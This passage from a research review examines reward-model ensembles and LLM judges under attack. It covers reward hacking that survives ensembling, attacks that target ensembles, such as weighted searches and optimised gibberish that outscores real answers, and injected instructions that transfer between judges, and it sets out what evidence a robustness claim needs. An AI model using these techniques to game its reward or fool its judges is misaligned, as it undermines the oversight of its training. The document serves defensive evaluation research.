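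The filter's effect is hard to separate from chance. On a sample of 1,000 prompts, the policy trained with the unfiltered mean of Gemini and DeepSeek scored 31.4. A filter that removed 5% of responses raised this to 33.0, but filters that removed 2% and 9% lowered it to 27.3 and 30.1. Removing 2% of responses is unlikely to do this much harm if removing 5% helps. Differences between training runs may be as large as the filter's effect, and the published HealthBench intervals don't include these differences because the intervals come from resampling the prompts. With DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, the policy trained with the filter but without confidence weighting scored 29.5, lower than with either judge alone.

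On a benchmark of hard science questions with known answers, models trained with the full method scored 41.2% and those trained with the best single judge scored 40.6%. With five training runs per method, the difference is not statistically significant.

### Better criteria for one judge

A developer can also improve a judge's instructions instead of adding judges. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed judge with 1.7 billion parameters. A larger Qwen3 model alternates between writing criteria for the judge to use on each question and answering questions, with the judge's scores as its reward for answers. When it writes criteria, it is rewarded for widening the judge's score gap between better and worse responses. These pairs come from the model's own responses and need no human labels. One way to build them is to treat the model's current responses as better than those from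 earlier in training.

With the trained criteria, the policy averaged 69.3% over twelve benchmarks after 500 updates. With the same judge but criteria written by GPT-4.1, it averaged 66.7%. The same judge can thus provide a more useful reward when its criteria are more specific. The trained criteria often contained intermediate results that the judge only had to look for in the response.

Li and colleagues also trained a policy with a Skywork reward model that chose the best response 86.4% of the time on RewardBench 2, and that policy did worst, at 59.7%. A developer who picks ensemble members by their benchmark accuracy could therefore pick ones that work poorly as training rewards.

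### Why the training results differ

Differences in calibration may explain part of the trouble with plain averages. Liu and colleagues examined further runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model, in which the filter removed about 25% of responses. GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating to 99.6% of those removed, so the judges' disagreement was mostly a difference in strictness. If GPT-4o-mini rated every response higher by the same amount, the difference would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The filter would still remove responses because of it, but rescaling the judges' ratings first would avoid this.

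Some of the leniency was selective. In one case, the criteria required a response to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. The response argued the opposite, and DeepSeek rightly gave it a low rating of 1.96, but GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99. The filter discards this response, so the policy learns nothing from it. Taking the minimum of the two ratings would have kept the low one and discouraged the response.

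Calibration can't explain the habits that survived in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, because every member rewarded them. Differences between members matter more there. That study provides the cleanest evidence of this because it varied the pretraining seed while keeping the architecture and preference data the same. But separate origins are not enough, since Rentschler and Roberts used models from four developers and the policy still found arguments that most of them accepted.

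Training length may also explain some of the conflict. Liu and colleagues trained for 100 updates, while Rentschler and Roberts saw the collapse only after accuracy had levelled off. If they had stopped at the peak, their four evaluators would have looked reliable. Similarly, ensembles did better in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning, which moved the policy much further. These results fit the simple model of the drift penalty, in which averaging slows the spread of flaws that few members have but not of flaws they share.

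Update counts are only roughly comparable across studies, because learning rates, batch sizes and penalties differ. A better test would train several policies against each of three scorers: a single judge, a plain mean and a filtered ensemble. Training would continue until well after the gold score peaks, and the results would plot that score against the policy's drift. If the ensemble's curve peaks later but then falls just as far, the ensemble has only delayed the failure.

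## What a pass against one kind of attack shows

An ensemble can look reliable because a training run ended before the gold score fell, or because an edit search ended too early. An attack that succeeds proves the ensemble has a flaw, but if it fails, either there was no flaw to find or the search didn't find it within its budget.

### What a failed search rules out

Suppose an attacker makes 300 independent attempts to fool an ensemble and never succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, all 300 fail with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. That probability is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so with 95% confidence, the attack's success rate is below about 1%. If the 300 attempts are three edits for each of 100 prompts, and the edits for a given prompt always succeed or fail together, the test has only 100 independent results, and the bound rises to about 3%.

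Even the lower bound allows some attacks to succeed. An attack with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row, but it would succeed about 50 times in 10,000 attempts. Neither bound applies to a different attack, or even to the same attack with more steps. Tamber and colleagues warn that a small attack budget can make a model look more robust than it is.

How much a failed attack should reassure a developer depends on how often the attack finds flaws that exist. Suppose the developer initially thinks an ensemble has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. If the attack finds such flaws 95% of the time, its failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds them 20% of the time, the probability is still about 44%. Running the same attack on a reward model with a known flaw gives a rough idea of how often it finds flaws.

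A lack of early progress by an attacker is also weak evidence that a defence works. In one test of a language model defence in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning achieved little until midway through training, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

### Ensembles that passed their first tests

Ensemble defences have been studied for longer in image classifiers than in reward models. An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly until the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* examined three combined defences. One of them simplifies the image with two filters and raises an alarm if the classifier's output changes much. Its developers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy on handwritten digits against attackers who did not know about the defence. An attack designed for this defence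 succeeded on every digit tested, with changes only 23% larger than those needed to beat the stronger filter alone.

On small colour photographs, fooling the whole system took smaller changes than fooling the single filter alone. An extra check can hardly make an attack easier, so the search against the single filter probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

Another of the three defences combined unrelated detectors and raised an alarm if any one did, much as taking the minimum lets one low score decide. Images built to fool one of the detectors fooled the other two only 21% and 18% of the time. In a transfer test with these images, the combination would have appeared to catch at least 82% of attacks. But when the researchers attacked all three detectors at once, the average change needed was 0.18, compared with 0.11 for an undefended classifier, and was still imperceptible.

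Tramèr and colleagues give the most detailed account of how such a defence fails. One of their targets was an ensemble whose members were trained to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong answers. They improved the attack step by step.

| Attack | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
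| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different search method added | 5% |
| Second method repeated on the remaining images | 0% |

Running the first method for more than 250 steps made no difference, so a careful experimenter might have taken 10% as the ensemble's true robustness. The original evaluation used several attacks, but three were nearly identical and likely to fail together. A second method that searched differently was more informative than another variant of the first.

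Tramèr and colleagues also attacked a majority vote of three models. A vote gives little guidance to a search for successful attacks, so they searched against the average of the models' probabilities instead, and accuracy fell to 1.5%.

Some researchers have treated a failed attack as evidence for the defence. *Robust Ensemble Model Training via Random Layer Sampling Against Adversarial Attack* (2020) reports that a simple attack struggled to fool more than ten sampled models at once, and interprets this as robustness. An attack that was too weak would produce the same result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that look robust against a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against the deployed system.

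### How a few members can mislead the rest

Ensemble defences often train their members to react differently to small changes. If a change raises one member's score and lowers another's, their gradients partly cancel in the average, and a search that follows the average gradient makes slow progress. The search may then fail even though the ensemble is easy to fool.

Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, designed an attack for this situation. For each member $m$, they define the margin $k_m$ as its score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label, and they define $k_E$ in the same way for the ensemble. The attack weights each member by

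$$\lambda_m = \frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}$$

which measures how much the ensemble's margin changes when that member's margin changes. Members that are already wrong get a weight of zero. When the ensemble averages probabilities, a member on the verge of changing its answer gets a high weight, while a very confident member gets a low one. With two labels, a member split 50–50 counts about 25 times as much as one that gives the correct label 99%. The attack follows a mixture of this weighted signal and the ensemble's own output, and it recalculates the weights at every step.

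An ensemble can be wrong even when most of its members are right. If three of eight members give the wrong label a probability of 95% and the other five give it 45%, the average is 64% and the ensemble picks the wrong label. Yu and colleagues found that fooling three of eight members could be enough to fool the ensemble when it averaged probabilities, and two of eight when it added up the raw scores.

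The next table shows accuracy under attack for four ensembles that average probabilities.

| Ensemble | Original kind of test | MORA |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, 3 members | 29.1% | 0.3% |
| TRS, 3 members | 19.7% | 7.6% |
| GAL, 8 members | 56.3% | 27.4% |
| Dverge, 8 members | 59.6% | 55.6% |

Dverge, which trains each member on images that fool the others, barely lost accuracy, so training for diversity sometimes helps. However, these figures are only for very small changes to the image. With changes twice as large, most of the ensembles had accuracy at or near zero.

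Voting was the least robust rule for most of the ensembles, even though it requires the attacker to fool at least half of the members. Adding up the raw scores was usually the most robust. The eight-member Dverge ensemble's accuracy was 46.1% with voting and 60.5% with summed raw scores.

An average of reward scores has the same weakness. As in the three-member example, one badly misled member can reverse a ranking that the others still get right. But MORA would need changes to attack an average. In a plain mean, every member has the same weight, so the formula for $\lambda_m$ adds nothing. Reward scores also have no upper limit, so an attacker can keep gaining by raising the score of a member that is already fooled, whereas MORA would shift to another. Reweighting should matter more for a vote or the minimum, because the members that decide the result change during the search.

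*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares defences against reward hacking. It separates mechanisms that researchers have established in a setting from analogies and from "proposed transfers", which are adaptations worth testing that have no measured result. Using MORA against reward models is a proposed transfer.

### Attackers can use ensembles too

An attacker who can't query the target may build an edit that fools several other models and hope that it also fools the target. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, analyse when this works. They define the transferability error of an altered input $z$ as

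$$TE(z) = L(z^*) - L(z)$$

where $L$ is the average loss over all the models the attacker might face, and $z^*$ is the altered input, within the permitted size of change, that makes this loss largest. An error of zero means that the attacker has found the most transferable change possible.

The attacker can't compute $L$, so the search uses the average loss over $N$ stand-in models. Yao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error that shrinks as $N$ grows and as the stand-ins become less dependent on one another. For the simple networks they analyse, both parts of the bound shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as many equally complex and equally dependent models would halve it. Diversity therefore helps the attacker as well as the defender, because a change that fools many unrelated models is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them.

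To test the theory, Yao and colleagues built attacks on up to 18 small image classifiers, then used them against a separate, larger network. The attacks succeeded more often as they added stand-ins. The bound assumes that the target comes from the same distribution of models as the stand-ins, although they discuss an extension. A private reward model built from a public language model and trained on public comparisons might roughly satisfy this assumption, but they did not test text.

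Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that injected instructions optimised on a small Llama model succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against GPT-4. It also cites a test in which gradient-guided suffixes fooled only the model they were built on. An ensemble that passes a transfer test with these suffixes may still be vulnerable to injected instructions.

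Later work on text scorers is less favourable to the attacker. In *Token Inflation* (2026), a dishonest provider inflates customers' bills and has to get generated blocks of text past several scorers. The researchers trained generators on blocks optimised against four or six scorers at once, and none of 100 newly generated blocks passed any scorer. The training blocks came from a slower search that kept only those with high enough scores, so the generators may be the reason for the failure. That search took 26.7 minutes per block with four scorers and 62.4 with six. The researchers conclude only that evading several scorers takes more resources, and they do not rule out success by a provider that has them.

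### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Edits start from an existing text and usually leave part of it intact, so they reach only a small region of the inputs that a reward model can score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested inputs far outside that region. Using only a reward model's scores, they trained an attacker to produce sequences that any human reader would recognise as nonsense. They did this in two ways for each of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward models. The Llama-based one had ranked first on RewardBench 2.

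| Text | Mean score, Llama-based model | Mean score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random gibberish | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, first method | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, second method | 43.8 | 14.8 |

On the Llama-based model, the optimised gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in 97.6% of responses with the first method and 100% with the second. On the Qwen-based model, the rates were 97.9% and 92.9%. Random gibberish succeeded 0% of the time on the Llama-based model and 1% on the Qwen-based model. If Zhang and colleagues had tried only random gibberish, they could have reported a near-perfect pass and a low upper bound on the success rate, which would have been correct for random gibberish but not for the optimised kind.

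The scores also depended on the length limit. With the first method, the average score from the Llama-based model was about 7 when responses were cut to 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's, but above 30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A test with the 1,792-token limit would have missed most of the problem.

The results also show that attempts on the same prompt can depend strongly on one another. With the second method, 57 of the 800 responses failed against the Qwen-based model, and 48 of those came from just six of the 100 prompts, where all eight responses failed. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of all eight failing on a given prompt would have been less than one in a billion.

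Zhang and colleagues attacked each reward model separately, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have rejected the gibberish. Averaging the raw scores might not have, even if gibberish made to fool one model did not fool the other. Suppose the Qwen-based model gave the first method's gibberish −7.9, the same score as random gibberish. The average of the two models would then be about 12.9, compared with 12.8 for GPT-5's answers. With the second method, the gibberish would beat GPT-5's answers by about 5 points. Taking the minimum of the two models' scores would reject both methods' gibberish, unless an attacker trained against both models found gibberish that each rates highly.

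Blocking known examples is not enough to stop such attacks. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an automated search of 1.5 million sentences that found new empty phrases judges mistake for correct answers.

### When one kind of attack is enough

A test with a single attack family takes few resources and is easy to repeat, so a developer can run it on every new version of a reward model. The developer can also use it to reject candidates early, because one successful attack is enough to show a flaw.

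Testing with one strong attack may reveal nearly as much as testing with many. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) compared one attack with a combination of 17 on the best-ranked defences for a standard set of small photographs, and the measured robustness differed by less than one percentage point. But image researchers had spent years improving these attacks, all of which search for small changes to pixels. Misspellings, injected instructions and optimised gibberish have much less in common, so passing a test against one of them may show less about the others.

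Tests that use one family of attack can also rank systems, if the attack is strong enough. In the table of image ensembles, ADP scored about 9 points above TRS on the original kind of test but 7 points below it under MORA. GAL and Dverge looked almost equally robust at first, but their scores differed by 28 points under MORA. A ranking is more trustworthy if it stays the same as the attack budget grows.

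Sometimes the real threat is limited too. A school might use a panel of judges to mark answers that pupils type under supervision, with one submission each and no access to the scores. Pupils can misspell words or add a phrase they've heard raises marks, but they can't run a search with 100,000 queries. Testing with misspellings and known phrases would match that threat fairly well. The same panel would need much harder tests before anyone used its scores to train a policy.

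### From "resisted this attack" to "robust"

The claims below run roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim about an ensemble | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| It resisted this attack at this budget | The number of prompts, steps and successes, an interval that allows for repeated attempts on a prompt, and a reward model that the same attack does fool |
| It resists this attack better than a single reward model | A new search against each system, on the same prompts and at several budgets |
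| It resists this attack family | Several different search methods that make the same kind of change, run until extra steps and restarts stop helping |
| It resists attackers who know how it works | Searches against the combined score, adapted to the aggregator and with access to the members' scores, preferably by people who did not build the ensemble |
| It resists unfamiliar attacks | Attack families that played no part in choosing the members, the aggregator or the training data, including newly written responses and gibberish |
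| It is safe to train a policy against | Long training runs with a trustworthy gold score, continued well after the policy stops improving |
| It is robust | A proof that covers every text within stated limits |

In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, the attack's success rate fell from 39.4% with three judges to 26.8% with five and 19.3% with seven. These results cover only one attack at one budget. It is unclear whether the search targeted the committees of judges, so the results aren't evidence about attackers who know how the committee works.

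Tests alone can't establish that an ensemble is robust to all edited text, because they can't cover every text. If skilled, independent attackers repeatedly failed to fool it, that would justify growing confidence within the limits they tested. A developer who calls an ensemble "robust" should state which changes the attackers tried, how many queries they used, and what they knew.
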